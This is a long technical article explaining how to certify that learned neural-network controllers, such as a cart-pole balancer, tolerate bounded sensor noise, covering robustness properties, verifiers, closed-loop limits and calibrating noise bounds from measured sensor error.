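# Certifying that a learned controller tolerates sensor noise, and what the certificate leaves open

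## Learned controllers and sensor error

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into actions. An early example is the flyball governor of the 1780s, which held a steam engine at a steady speed. As the shaft turned faster, two balls swung outwards and a linkage closed the throttle. An engineer designed that rule and could inspect it. In a learned controller, also called a policy and written π, the rule is usually a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program tunes the weights until the function's outputs work well as actions.

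Sensors are never exact, so every controller acts on readings that are a little wrong. Nobody can tell by inspecting a network's weights whether a small error in a reading will change the action slightly or drastically. Certification is an attempt to prove mathematically that reading errors up to a stated size change the action by at most a stated amount. Such a proof does not establish that the machine stays safe, because each action also affects the next reading.

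### The feedback loop

In the textbook *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2006) use "feedback" to mean the connection of two or more systems so that they influence one another. The systems form a closed loop when their connections make a ring, and an open loop when that ring is broken.

*Cart Pole*, a simulated task in Gymnasium, a software library for training controllers, is a small example. A pole is hinged to a cart on a frictionless track, and the controller has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. At every step it receives four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity) and returns one of the two pushes. An attempt, or episode, ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

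Real sensors measure the true state s of the cart and pole with some error e, so at each step the controller receives the observation o = s + e. From this observation it computes an action, a = π(o). The action and the current true state then determine the next true state, s′ = f(s, a), where f stands for the physics, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the pole leans half a degree to the right, but the angle sensor is off by one degree to the left and reads half a degree left. A controller that pushes the cart towards the lean will push it left, which is correct for the reading. This moves the cart out from under the pole, which is falling to the right, and the next step begins with a larger lean.

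Sensor noise affects a controller's actions only through feedback. A cart that ignored its sensors would be immune to their noise, but its pole would fall over. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2019) lists as one of the bad properties of feedback that it "feeds measurement noise into the system", and this is true of any controller that uses sensors.

### How a network becomes a controller

Reinforcement learning is one of two common ways to train a controller. A training program lets the network act, scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and adjusts the weights to favour behaviour that scored higher. In cart-pole, the reward is 1 for every step, so the controller that balances longest gets the best score. This reward doesn't account for sensor error, so any tolerance the trained network has for it is accidental unless the designers add it on purpose.

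The other way to train a controller is to have it imitate an expert. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) trained networks to reproduce the choices of an expert controller for a simulated rover. The expert uses a model of the rover's motion to plan ahead before each action. One of the networks takes two position coordinates and a heading, passes them through two layers of 128 units and returns a turning rate. It has about 17,000 weights, which is small by current standards.

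That network uses the most common kind of unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU). *Neural Network Verification in Control*, a tutorial (Everett, 2021), describes a ReLU layer with two equations. The layer first computes weighted sums of its inputs, z = Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. It then replaces every negative entry of z with zero. The last layer skips this second step so that the network can return negative numbers.

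Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the one-unit example f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + 3. At x = 0.4, 2x − 1 is −0.2, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the output is 3. At x = 0.6, 2x − 1 is 0.2 and the output is 3.2. The graph is flat up to x = 0.5 and then rises with slope 2. A full network of such units has the same structure in more dimensions, with many flat pieces joined along creases.

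The number of facets causes trouble. Each of the rover network's 256 hidden units is either at zero or above it, which allows up to 2^256 combinations, roughly 10^77, even if most never occur. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) contrasts the simple arithmetic inside a network with the difficulty of proving anything about its outputs. For ReLU networks the exact problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and Everett notes that solving it exactly often takes too long even at reasonable sizes.

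### Sensor error, disturbances and the worst case

A gust of wind that hits the pole is a different problem from a misread angle. The gust changes the true state. The misreading changes only what the controller receives, and it reaches the machine by way of the action. With d for the gust, one step of the loop becomes

s′ = f(s, π(s + e), d).

Lin and colleagues separate the same two inputs in their equations, as a disturbance d and a perceptual error e. Reducing the effect of one can increase the effect of the other. For example, a sluggish controller passes on little of e but is slow to correct for d.

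A guarantee against uncertainty about the system does not imply a guarantee against sensor error, or the reverse. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) train network controllers together with certificates of robustness to disturbances and uncertainty about the system. They certify regions up to 78 times larger than a comparison method does. Such a certificate covers a misread angle only if the model includes that sensor error. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction within reinforcement learning in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. An older theory, the robust Markov decision process, gives the controller the true state and lets the environment vary, which suits a pole of uncertain mass or length. Their version keeps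 the environment fixed and changes only the observation. They give the example of a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates and hits a wall because the coordinates are slightly wrong.

One can treat sensor error as random, with a known distribution, and calculate the controller's average performance or its probability of failure. Alternatively, one can set a limit on the error, the noise bound ε, and determine what happens under the most damaging error within it. Zhang and colleagues describe the second approach in terms of an adversary who picks the error, but this adversary is a mathematical device for taking a maximum, and the errors they have in mind include ordinary sensor inaccuracy.

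Bounding the worst case is useful even when nobody is attacking, mostly because the random model relies on assumptions that real sensors violate. Suppose the errors over fifty steps are independent and each is equally likely to fall left or right. The chance that all fifty fall to the left is 2^−50, about one in 10^15, so no practical number of simulated runs would be likely to include that sequence. But an angle sensor mounted slightly crooked produces it every time. A worst-case bound covers the crooked sensor without anyone having to foresee it, provided that the error stays within ε.

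Good performance with perfect sensors is also a poor guide to robustness against sensor error. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state problem in which the best controller under exact observation receives no reward once the adversary mixes up its observations, while a controller that acts at random still receives some. The example is artificial, but it shows that performing well with exact observations does not guarantee robustness.

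Worst-case analysis is pessimistic. A controller may fail the check because of a sequence of errors that its sensors will never produce, and may then run for years without trouble. Whether this pessimism matters depends on how serious a failure would be.

### Testing and proof

The obvious alternative to a proof is to try the controller out. Consider a network of three ReLU units,

g(x) = 1000·ReLU(x − 0.500) − 2000·ReLU(x − 0.501) + 1000·ReLU(x − 0.502).

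A learned controller with one input could output zero everywhere except for inputs between 0.500 and 0.502, where its output rises to 1 and falls back. Testing it at every hundredth from 0 to 1 gives 101 zeros and misses the spike. With four inputs, the same spacing would take about 100 million tests and could still miss a spike.

Testing works better when an algorithm searches for failures. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab describe methods that search a simulator for disturbances, including sensor noise, that make the system fail. Any failure found this way is real, at least in the simulator, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

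Lin and colleagues measured how much random testing can miss. For each starting state on a grid, they simulated 10,000 runs of the rover's expert controller with random errors inside the allowed range, and compared the results with a worst-case computation. The random runs missed many of the unsafe states. The estimates had settled within the first tenth of the samples, so more runs would hardly have helped. The worst-case method also returned explicit sequences of errors that end in a collision, so the gap is not explained by that method overestimating the danger.

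A program that attempts such proofs is called a verifier. Li and colleagues present one called α,β-CROWN, which returns one of three answers: verified, falsified or unknown. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves a property or finds a counterexample, which is an input that violates the property. Safety depends on soundness, but soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. Most fast methods are sound but incomplete, so "unknown" may mean that the controller is dangerous or only that the calculation was too imprecise to prove it safe.

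Usage of the term "complete" varies. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it accepts every true property. By that definition, a search for counterexamples that reports success whenever it finds none is complete, since a true property has no counterexamples, but it is not sound. Their main point is that a proof about the network as a function on real numbers may not hold for the deployed network, because the computer on board rounds at each operation. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes to 1 in double precision and to 0 in single precision. They built networks that exploit such differences to misbehave only once deployed, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. These networks were deliberately designed to make the gap between proof and deployment large, but ordinary networks have a gap too.

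### Measuring error and sensitivity

An observation with four channels has an error with four entries. A noise bound limits the size of this error, as measured by a rule called a norm. For the error (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0), the ∞-norm is the largest absolute value, 0.04. The 2-norm is the ordinary length, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The 1-norm is the sum of the absolute values, 0.07.

A limit of ε on the ∞-norm allows a box of errors, in which every channel can be off by ε at once. A limit of ε on the 2-norm allows a ball, in which a large error on one channel leaves less room for error on the others. The box is usually the better description because a large error in one sensor does not reduce the possible error in a separate sensor. In four dimensions, the box's corners lie 2ε from the centre, twice the radius of the ball. A single ε would also be arbitrary for the cart-pole, since the first entry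 of its error is a distance and the third is an angle. In one of their rover experiments, Lin and colleagues limited the error to half a metre in each position coordinate and 0.1 radian in the heading.

Sensitivity has a standard measure too. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs, so that

‖π(x) − π(y)‖ ≤ L·‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

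If the observation is off by at most ε, the action is off by at most Lε. For the one-unit example ReLU(2x − 1) + 3, L is 2, the steepest slope on the graph. At x = 0.4 with ε = 0.2, the output is therefore guaranteed to move by at most 0.4. It actually moves by at most 0.2, because the graph is flat from 0.2 to 0.5 and rises only between 0.5 and 0.6. Since L is the steepest slope anywhere, including far from the state in question, the bound always holds but is often loose.

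If a controller's Lipschitz constant is known, tests can prove a limit on how far its untested outputs differ from the tested ones. With a test at every hundredth, every input between 0 and 1 is within 0.005 of a tested one. In the one-unit example, each untested output is therefore within 0.01 of the output at the nearest tested input. The spike has a constant of 1000, so the same calculation gives a limit of 5, which is useless for an output that never exceeds 1.

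Gymnasium's cart-pole has only two actions, push left and push right, so a sensor error either leaves the action unchanged or switches it to the other one. A network for this task typically computes a score for each push and picks the push with the larger score. The scores have a Lipschitz constant, but it is more useful to know whether a sensor error within ε can reverse their order.

### From one decision to a run of decisions

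Everything so far concerns a single pass through the network. A typical claim is that, at a given true state, no reading error up to ε changes the force on the cart by more than η. A claim about a whole run would be that the pole stays within 12 degrees for 500 steps as long as no reading error exceeds ε. The single-pass claim does not involve the physics f, so it would remain true if the pole were replaced with one twice as heavy, even though the heavier pole might well fall.

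*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) distinguishes open-loop from closed-loop verification and describes the closed-loop kind as often even more difficult. In a closed loop, the network's output affects its next input, so deviations that are harmless individually can add up. One strategy is to unroll the loop over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. Another is to replace the system with a simplified model that has discrete states, for which a proof can cover runs of unlimited length.

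To get a guarantee for a real machine, an engineer first states the property precisely enough for a program to check. The engineer then sets the noise bound from the errors that the machine's actual sensors make, because otherwise the proof may not apply to that machine. The next step is to compute how far noise within that bound can move the controller's action. If the action can move too far, the controller often has to be retrained. Only the last step, proving the property for the whole control loop, requires a model of the physics.

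## Writing the robustness guarantee as a checkable statement

A verifier cannot work with "the action changes only slightly". It needs the state, the allowed errors and the tolerated change. Write x for the true state and δ for the sensor error (the s and e of the loop equation). The basic property at a state x is

‖π(x + δ) − π(x)‖ ≤ η for every δ with |δᵢ| ≤ εᵢ in each channel i.

The perturbation set around x is the set of observations x + δ that the noise bound allows. The action deviation at x is the smallest η for which the inequality holds, and a local certificate is a proof of the inequality.

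A small invented controller will serve as the example. It balances a pole by pushing the cart with a force F, in newtons, which it computes from the lean θ in degrees and the rate of lean ω in degrees per second:

F(θ, ω) = θ + 0.1ω + 9·ReLU(θ − 3) − 9·ReLU(θ − 3.2).

Positive values mean "to the right" throughout. The force grows by 1 newton per degree of lean, except between 3 and 3.2 degrees, where training produced a steeper slope of 10 newtons per degree. Suppose the angle reading can be off by up to 0.5 degrees and the rate reading by up to 2 degrees per second. At a lean of 1 degree and a rate of zero, the controller applies 1 newton if the readings are exact. With the worst readings, (1.5, 2) and (0.5, −2), it applies 1.7 and 0.3 newtons, so the action deviation is 0.7 newtons.

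A verifier usually receives the property in negated form, as a query for a reading with θ between 0.5 and 1.5 and ω between −2 and 2 for which F is above 1.7 or below 0.3. Any such reading is a counterexample, and a proof that none exists proves the property. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a standard language for these queries. Each query declares the network's inputs and outputs, gives their number type, and lists inequalities on them. The type "real" lets the solver ignore rounding, so anyone who chooses it accepts that the proof may not hold for the deployed network, the gap that Szász and colleagues exploited.

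### Which quantity to solve for

If x, ε and η are all given, the answer is yes or no. An engineer who already has the sensors will want to fix ε and find the smallest η. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, pose the problem this way for a whole input domain. (They write δ for the input bound and ε for the output change, so symbols need checking from paper to paper.)

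An engineer who is still choosing sensors starts with a tolerated η and wants the largest ε for which the guarantee holds, called the certified radius. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) reserve "certification" for returning a radius and "verification" for checking a given ε, though they note that usage varies.

Binary search can find the radius even if the verifier returns only yes or no. Suppose the tolerated deviation is 1.5 newtons and both noise bounds are multiplied by a common factor k. At a lean of 1 degree, the property fails for k = 4, where the deviation is 2.8 newtons, and holds for k = 2, where it is 1.4 newtons. It then fails for 3, 2.5 and 2.25 and holds for 2.125, so after six queries the limit is known to lie between 2.125 and 2.25. The exact limit is 1.5/0.7, about 2.14, which corresponds to an angle error of 1.07 degrees. The search works because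 smaller perturbation sets lie inside larger ones, so a property that holds for one k holds for every smaller k. If an incomplete verifier returns "unknown", the search treats that as a failure, so the resulting radius may be too small but never too large.

The radius can vary greatly from state to state. At a lean of 3 degrees, the invented controller reaches 1.5 newtons at k = 0.29, an angle error of only 0.14 degrees. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a solver for ReLU networks, reports similar variation in a network that chooses turning advisories to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding. At three of five test points, the advisory stayed the same for errors of up to 0.1 in every network input. At another, the solver found a counterexample at 0.05 and a proof at 0.025. Larger radii also take longer to check; one point took six seconds at 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1.

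One can also make the output tolerance proportional to the sensor error. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, call the basic property standard robustness and compare it with Lipschitz robustness, which requires ‖π(x + δ) − π(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖ throughout the perturbation set. Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with η = Lε, but standard robustness does not imply Lipschitz robustness with the same L. For example, at 3 degrees the invented controller's output deviates by at most 2.5 newtons within its noise bound, but an error of two-fifths of the bound causes a deviation of 2.08 newtons, where proportionality would allow 1. For image classifiers trained towards the Lipschitz property, the verifier proved standard robustness at 100% of test images in one dataset and 97% in another, and Lipschitz robustness at none.

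Whichever form an engineer chooses, the noise bound ε and the tolerance η should appear as separate numbers. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) works around a limitation of its tools by setting η to a constant divided by ε. For one network and one constant, the share of training points that passed fell from 96.1% to 17% as ε rose from 0.0001 to 0.001. But η tightened from 0.1 to 0.01 at the same time, so the drop does not measure the effect of noise alone.

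### Units and the shape of the perturbation set

With a single ε of 2 for both inputs, the invented controller would have to tolerate a lean reading that is off by 2 degrees. Its deviation at 1 degree of lean would come out as 2.2 newtons, three times the real figure. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by giving each channel its own bound. They divide each error by that bound and limit the norm of the result:

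‖(δ₁/ε₁, …, δₙ/εₙ)‖ₚ ≤ 1.

The choice of p sets the shape of the noise set, which in two channels is a rectangle for p = ∞, an ellipse for p = 2 and a diamond for p = 1. Wherever the controller is linear with slopes gᵢ, the largest deviation is ‖(ε₁g₁, …, εₙgₙ)‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. At 1 degree of lean, the two products εᵢgᵢ are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The largest deviation is then 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 newtons for the rectangle, √(0.5² + 0.2²) = 0.54 newtons for the ellipse and 0.5 newtons for the diamond. For separate sensors, the rectangle's 0.7 is the right figure.

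Many papers rescale the inputs and use one ε for all of them, as Zhang and colleagues do in their simulated robots. The physical error that ε represents then depends on how each input was scaled. The drone controller's pitch angle has a range of 0.86 and its horizontal position a range of about 41, so a rescaled error of 0.01 is 0.0086 in pitch and 0.41 in position. Kessler and colleagues built the rescaling into one version of their network as extra layers, so the noise bound can stay in physical units. Each εᵢ has to come from measurements of the sensors.

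If a controller returns a force and a torque, each should also have its own η. Wang and colleagues define the property separately for each output.

### One state, a region or every state

The basic property concerns one state. A regional claim extends it to every x in a region R, and a global claim extends it to every x in the input domain. For the invented controller, the deviation is 0.7 newtons wherever the lean is below 2.5 degrees or above 3.7, and reaches 2.5 newtons at 3 degrees. A regional claim for leans of up to 2.5 degrees either way can therefore use η = 0.7, but one for leans of up to 12 degrees needs η = 2.5.

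Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that the point version does not necessarily carry over to unchecked states. Suppose an engineer certifies 1,001 states, combining 13 leans from −12 to 12 degrees in steps of 2 with 77 rates. Every certificate bounds the deviation at 0.7 newtons, because neither 2 nor 4 degrees is close enough to the steep stretch. All 1,001 certificates are correct, yet the deviation at 3 degrees is 2.5 newtons. States taken from a log are usually a worse choice than this grid because they cluster where the controller was doing well.

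Extra channels make the gaps much larger. If the state also includes the cart's position (within 2.4 metres of the centre, measured to 1 centimetre) and its speed (up to 2 metres per second, measured to 5 centimetres per second), and the pole's rate can reach 60 degrees per second, a thousand perturbation sets fill at most one part in 7,000 of the state space. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks (2025)* speeds up checking by analysing similar inputs together, which helps, but the result is still a finite list of neighbourhoods.

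Point certificates can together cover a region if they overlap properly. With the two original channels, 720 rectangles, each 1 degree by 4 degrees per second, tile the whole range. Each rectangle needs one certificate, at its centre c, with the noise bounds doubled. Any true state in the rectangle is within ε of c, so its observations are within 2ε of c. The forces for the true state and the observation are therefore both within η of F(c), and differ by at most 2η. With four channels, the same tiling needs 6.9 million certificates.

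The alternative is a regional query, which makes x a variable as well. A point query needs only one copy of the network because π(x) is a known number. When x also varies, the verifier has to compare two copies, one receiving x and the other x + δ. The query language of Roy and colleagues lets users declare that two networks are equal, so that a solver can share deductions between the copies. Katz and colleagues found regional queries much harder than point queries. The second copy doubles the number of units, and a large region leaves more of them free to be either on or off.

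Methods have since handled larger networks, at least for some versions of the problem. Wang and colleagues bounded global deviation for networks of more than 5,000 units in five hours, using estimates that are safe but not exact. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) reached layers of 500 units for a version restricted to confident classifications, where the earlier method had managed 15 units. A small controller such as the 256-unit rover network is within this range, but being small enough does not guarantee a useful bound.

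### Certifying around the observation

So far x has been the true state, but the controller receives only the observation o = x + δ when it runs. If the allowed errors are symmetric, o lies in the perturbation set around x exactly when x lies in the set around o. A certificate centred on o therefore covers every state in that set, including the true one.

Suppose the readings are 1 degree and zero. The true lean is then between 0.5 and 1.5 degrees, and the certificate at that reading guarantees that the applied force of 1 newton is within 0.7 newtons of the force that exact readings would have produced. For lopsided errors, the set has to be reflected, because when the sensor reads between 0 and 1 degree too high, the true lean is between 0 and 1 degree below the reading.

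Everett and colleagues use this idea during operation. At each step they bound the predicted value of every available action over all the states consistent with the observation, and choose the action with the best guaranteed worst case. Wang and colleagues consider even approximate certification at each step too slow for most practical systems. They add that it cannot support a claim about the next three seconds, because those observations have not been made yet. Small networks and fast bounds weaken the first objection, but the second remains however fast the computer is, and it is the main reason to want regional claims.

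### Discrete actions

Suppose the controller can only push with a force of 10 newtons, as in Gymnasium's cart-pole. It pushes right if F is positive and left if F is negative. The property to prove is that no allowed error changes the direction of the push. At 1 degree of lean, F stays between 0.3 and 1.7, so the property holds. At half a degree, F ranges from −0.2 to 1.2, so an allowed error can reverse the push.

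A Lipschitz constant L gives a quick way to compute a guaranteed radius. Brau and colleagues divide the margin between the two highest scores by a multiple of L. When a box limits the errors, the divisor is 2L, because one score can fall while the other rises. If the two pushes have scores F/2 and −F/2, and errors are measured in multiples of the noise bound, the margin at 1 degree is 1. L is 2.6 because of the steep stretch two degrees away, so the guaranteed radius is 1/5.2, or 0.19 times the noise bound, while the true radius is 1.43 times the bound.

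No useful controller of this kind can keep its choice unchanged under noise at every state. If it sometimes pushes left and sometimes right, it has to switch somewhere, and noise can change its choice at states close to the switch. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks (2024)* notes that only very artificial functions avoid this. Katz and colleagues address the problem by limiting the change in the scores instead. Athavale and colleagues compare choices only when the network is confident about both. They justify ignoring the rest with cases where a person can inspect a doubtful classification, but there is no time for that while a pole is falling. For a controller, the exemption is acceptable only if either push is safe near the switch, which depends on the physics.

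Discrete actions have a large advantage because a certificate can show that no allowed error changes the action at all. If that holds for every decision in an episode, the episode unfolds as it would have with exact readings, so the score is guaranteed too. A small but nonzero η gives no such guarantee. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of decisions during play that no allowed error could change, for video-game controllers they had trained to be robust. With pixel errors of up to 1/255 of the full range, the share was 47.5% in RoadRunner and 100% in Pong, so the Pong certificates also guarantee the score in the episodes tested.

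### Controllers that read a history

Suppose the cart has no rate sensor, and the controller works out ω from two angle readings taken 0.02 seconds apart. Away from the steep stretch the force becomes

F = θₜ + 0.1·(θₜ − θₜ₋₁)/0.02 = 6θₜ − 5θₜ₋₁.

If each reading can be off by 0.5 degrees independently, the deviation is 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 newtons, nearly eight times the earlier figure. A crooked sensor adds the same error to both readings, so most of the error cancels and the deviation is 0.5 newtons. If the error can change by at most 0.02 degrees between readings, the deviation is 0.6 newtons. A noise bound for a history therefore has to limit both the size of the error and how fast it changes. Otherwise, the property may require the controller to tolerate errors that the sensor never makes.

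Some controllers have a memory that depends on past readings. The collision-avoidance system in *Reluplex* uses a separate network for each previous advisory, and a certificate for one network assumes that advisory. If an earlier misreading changed the advisory, the controller uses a different network. A property for such a controller has to compare two whole sequences of readings, one exact and one erroneous, with the controller starting from the same memory in both. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations (2026)* treats controllers with a finite memory, but measures the damage by the loss in expected reward. It fixes a tolerated loss and solves for the largest change in the observation probabilities that stays within it.

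### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

The local property leaves out what happens after the action. Zhang and colleagues supply a model that includes it, based on the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical setting of reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process consists of states S, actions A, a reward function R, probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for the next state, and a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The state-adversarial version adds the perturbation set B(s), which makes it a list of six items, (S, A, B, R, p, γ). A function ν turns each true state s into the observed state ν(s), which must lie in B(s). For a controller without randomness, one step is

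a = π(ν(s)), then s′ drawn from p(· | s, a).

If ν maps a lean of 1 degree and a rate of zero to (0.5, −2), the example controller responds to that false reading by pushing with 0.3 newtons, but the pole continues from its true lean of 1 degree. In a robust Markov decision process, the controller reads the true state, so its action is a = π(s), and the next state s′ is drawn from some p̃ in a set of possible transition probabilities.

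The main analysis assumes that ν is fixed, so the same state always produces the same misreading. This assumption fits a miscalibrated sensor better than one whose error drifts. Zhang and colleagues leave errors that depend on time or history to later work.

Even with a fixed ν, there may be no controller that is best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a three-state example in which γ = 0.99 and an adversary may swap any state for any other. Always choosing the first action has a value of 100 from two of the states and 0 from the third, while choosing at random has a value of 50 from each.

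### A constant controller passes

If we replace the invented controller with F = 0, the new controller ignores its sensors and lets the pole fall. Its action deviation is zero for every state and noise bound, its certified radius is infinite, and its Lipschitz constant is 0. The random controller in the three-state example is also immune to noise because it behaves identically in every state. Everett and colleagues describe a rule that trades performance against sensitivity, and at its extreme the rule ignores performance.

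The property also doesn't distinguish a good controller F from its opposite, −F, which has the same deviations at every state but pushes the cart away from the lean. Brau and colleagues make this point about classifiers, for which a certificate shows that a prediction is stable but not whether it is correct. They count the test inputs that are both correctly classified and robust. That count is hard to apply to controllers, because they rarely have a single correct output to compare against.

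A second property can rule out the useless cases. For example, it could require that whenever the pole leans at least 2 degrees to the right and is not swinging back, every allowed observation produces a push to the right of at least 1 newton. The invented controller satisfies this, since its smallest force in those states is 2 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 newtons, while F = 0 and −F both fail. Kessler and colleagues checked a similar requirement for their drone, which is supposed to glide along a sloping line. They found that the drone had to be 46 units above the line before the ordinary network was certain to pitch it down, and 30 units above for a network trained to be robust, which they call too wide for real use. Both networks had passed the local robustness check at every training point under its looser settings.

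## Setting the noise bound from measured sensor error

The invented controller's noise bounds, 0.5 degrees and 2 degrees per second, were assumed. Many studies likewise use a conventional figure instead of measuring their sensors. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) trained very small networks in simulation and ran them on a physical cart-pole and a physical quadrotor. During training they multiplied each sensor reading by 1 + w, where w is a random number with a standard deviation of 5%, a figure they took from earlier work. Under this model a reading of zero has no error, but a crooked angle sensor is just as wrong when the pole is upright, which is where a balancing controller spends most of its time. The networks did transfer to the hardware, but the 5% figure doesn't help in choosing which ε to certify.

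### Recording the sensor beside a reference

To measure the error, the engineer records the sensor's readings alongside those of a more accurate instrument and subtracts one from the other. In robotics laboratories this reference is usually a motion-capture system, a set of cameras that tracks markers on the machine. For the pole, a high-resolution encoder on the hinge would do. If the reference is accurate to 0.02 degrees, the engineer has to add 0.02 degrees to the largest error in the recording. The two instruments' clocks also have to agree. If the reference's time stamps are 10 milliseconds late while the pole swings at 60 degrees per second, the recording shows an error of 0.6 degrees even when the sensor is exact.

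The machine should be doing its normal work during the recording, since vibration, heat and fast motion cause errors that don't appear when a sensor is tested on a bench. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) reports tests on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with motor encoders and an inertial unit, which senses acceleration and rotation. The robot estimates its position from its own movements, and it underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18% compared with motion capture.

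A fixed ε can't cover an error like that for long. The error would exceed half a metre, the bound in one of the rover experiments, after 2.8 metres of walking. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues let the bound grow by 0.1 metres per second in each position coordinate until the rover switches on its headlights, which resets the error to zero. At the rover's speed of 1 metre per second, the allowance is 10% of the distance travelled. That would be too small for the Go2, though the two figures need not agree, since the rover uses cameras and the Go2 doesn't.

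### The parts of the error

One could take the largest error in the recordings as ε and stop there. Separating the causes is more work, but it shows which parts will change outside the laboratory. Here is the breakdown for an invented angle sensor:

| Part of the error | How to find it | Largest size |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, a constant offset | Average the error over a whole recording | 0.10° |
| Drift, a slow change in the offset | Compare averages from the start and the end | 0.03° |
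| Random scatter | Take the standard deviation with the pole at rest, 0.05°, and multiply by 4.4 | 0.22° |
| Quantisation, rounding to the sensor's smallest step | Halve the step of 0.1° | 0.05° |
| Delay | Find the time shift that best aligns sensor and reference, 5 ms, and multiply by the fastest swing, 20° per second | 0.10° |

The total is 0.5 degrees, the bound used in the earlier examples. (The factor of 4.4 comes from a calculation below.) Engineers often combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 0.27 degrees here. That is reasonable for a typical error, but a worst-case bound needs the plain sum, because a sensor that is both crooked and late can also have a large random error.

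Some of these figures depend on how the machine moves. If the pole can swing at 60 degrees per second, the delay contributes 0.3 degrees and the total rises to 0.7. Other figures can be reduced. For example, the engineer can use software to subtract the part of the bias that is the same in every recording, so that only the variation between recordings counts toward the total.

The sum doesn't account for missing readings. Control software commonly repeats the last value when a reading is missing. After three missed readings at intervals of 0.02 seconds, that value is 0.06 seconds old, and if the measured angle is changing at 20 degrees per second, the value is off by 1.2 degrees. The engineer can enlarge ε to cover the longest gap allowed, or program a separate response to gaps. Some dropouts look like valid readings. In *Case Study* (2019), for example, reflections made a racing car's laser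 scanner miss walls, and cars with verified controllers crashed.

A noise bound should come with the conditions under which it holds. *ScenicProver* (2025) states these conditions for a simulated drone with two position estimates. The bound on the satellite-based estimate assumes adequate reception, and the bound on the camera-based one assumes light wind, because strong wind tilts the drone and the camera loses the ground features it was tracking.

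### Two standard deviations from the datasheet

Recording sensor error takes time, but manufacturers usually publish a standard deviation σ for their sensors. Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to 2σ, which they say accounts for the worst case "with 95% confidence". They point out that a Gaussian (bell-curve) error has no largest value, so no finite bound covers every possible error.

The 95% applies to one reading of one channel. A Gaussian error stays within 2σ with probability 0.9545, so four independent channels all stay within it with probability 0.9545⁴, or 0.83. An episode of 200 steps has 800 readings, and the chance that all of them stay within 2σ is

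0.9545^800 ≈ 6.6 × 10^−17.

On average, 36 readings per episode have errors outside the 2σ bound. Everett and colleagues use the bound to choose one action at a time, where an occasional miss may do little harm. But a proof that covers a whole episode and assumes every error is below 2σ would apply to almost no episodes.

For all 800 readings to stay inside the bound with probability 99%, each one must do so with probability 0.99^(1/800), or 0.9999874, which requires a bound of 4.37σ. If the invented controller's bounds of 0.5 degrees and 2 degrees per second were two standard deviations, they would have to grow by a factor of 2.19. The action deviation at 1 degree of lean would then rise from 0.7 to 1.53 newtons, slightly above the tolerance of 1.5 newtons in the binary-search example.

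This result hardly depends on the errors being independent. Even if they are dependent, the union bound says that the chance of at least one of 800 readings having an error outside the noise bound is at most 800 times the chance for a single reading. Setting that product to 1% again gives a noise bound of 4.37σ.

The assumption that errors follow a bell curve matters much more. The calculation depends on how often errors exceed 4.37σ. Under a bell curve, that happens once in 80,000 readings, but a datasheet's σ doesn't show how often it really happens. If the shape of the error distribution is unknown, Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of exceeding kσ to 1/k². Covering the 800 readings would then take k = 283, which is 14 degrees for the sensor in the table. The datasheet also can't include errors from installing the sensor. For the same sensor, 2σ is 0.1 degrees, a fifth of the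 total.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. The engineer records 99 episodes, compares the sensor readings with a reference, and keeps the largest error from each episode. The largest of these 99 errors becomes the noise bound.

Suppose the 99 recorded episodes and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally probable. Then the next episode is no more likely than any other to contain the largest error, so the chance that it does is at most 1 in 100. The largest error in the 99 recorded episodes therefore bounds the error throughout the next episode with probability at least 99%. With four-second episodes, the calibration takes less than seven minutes of recording.

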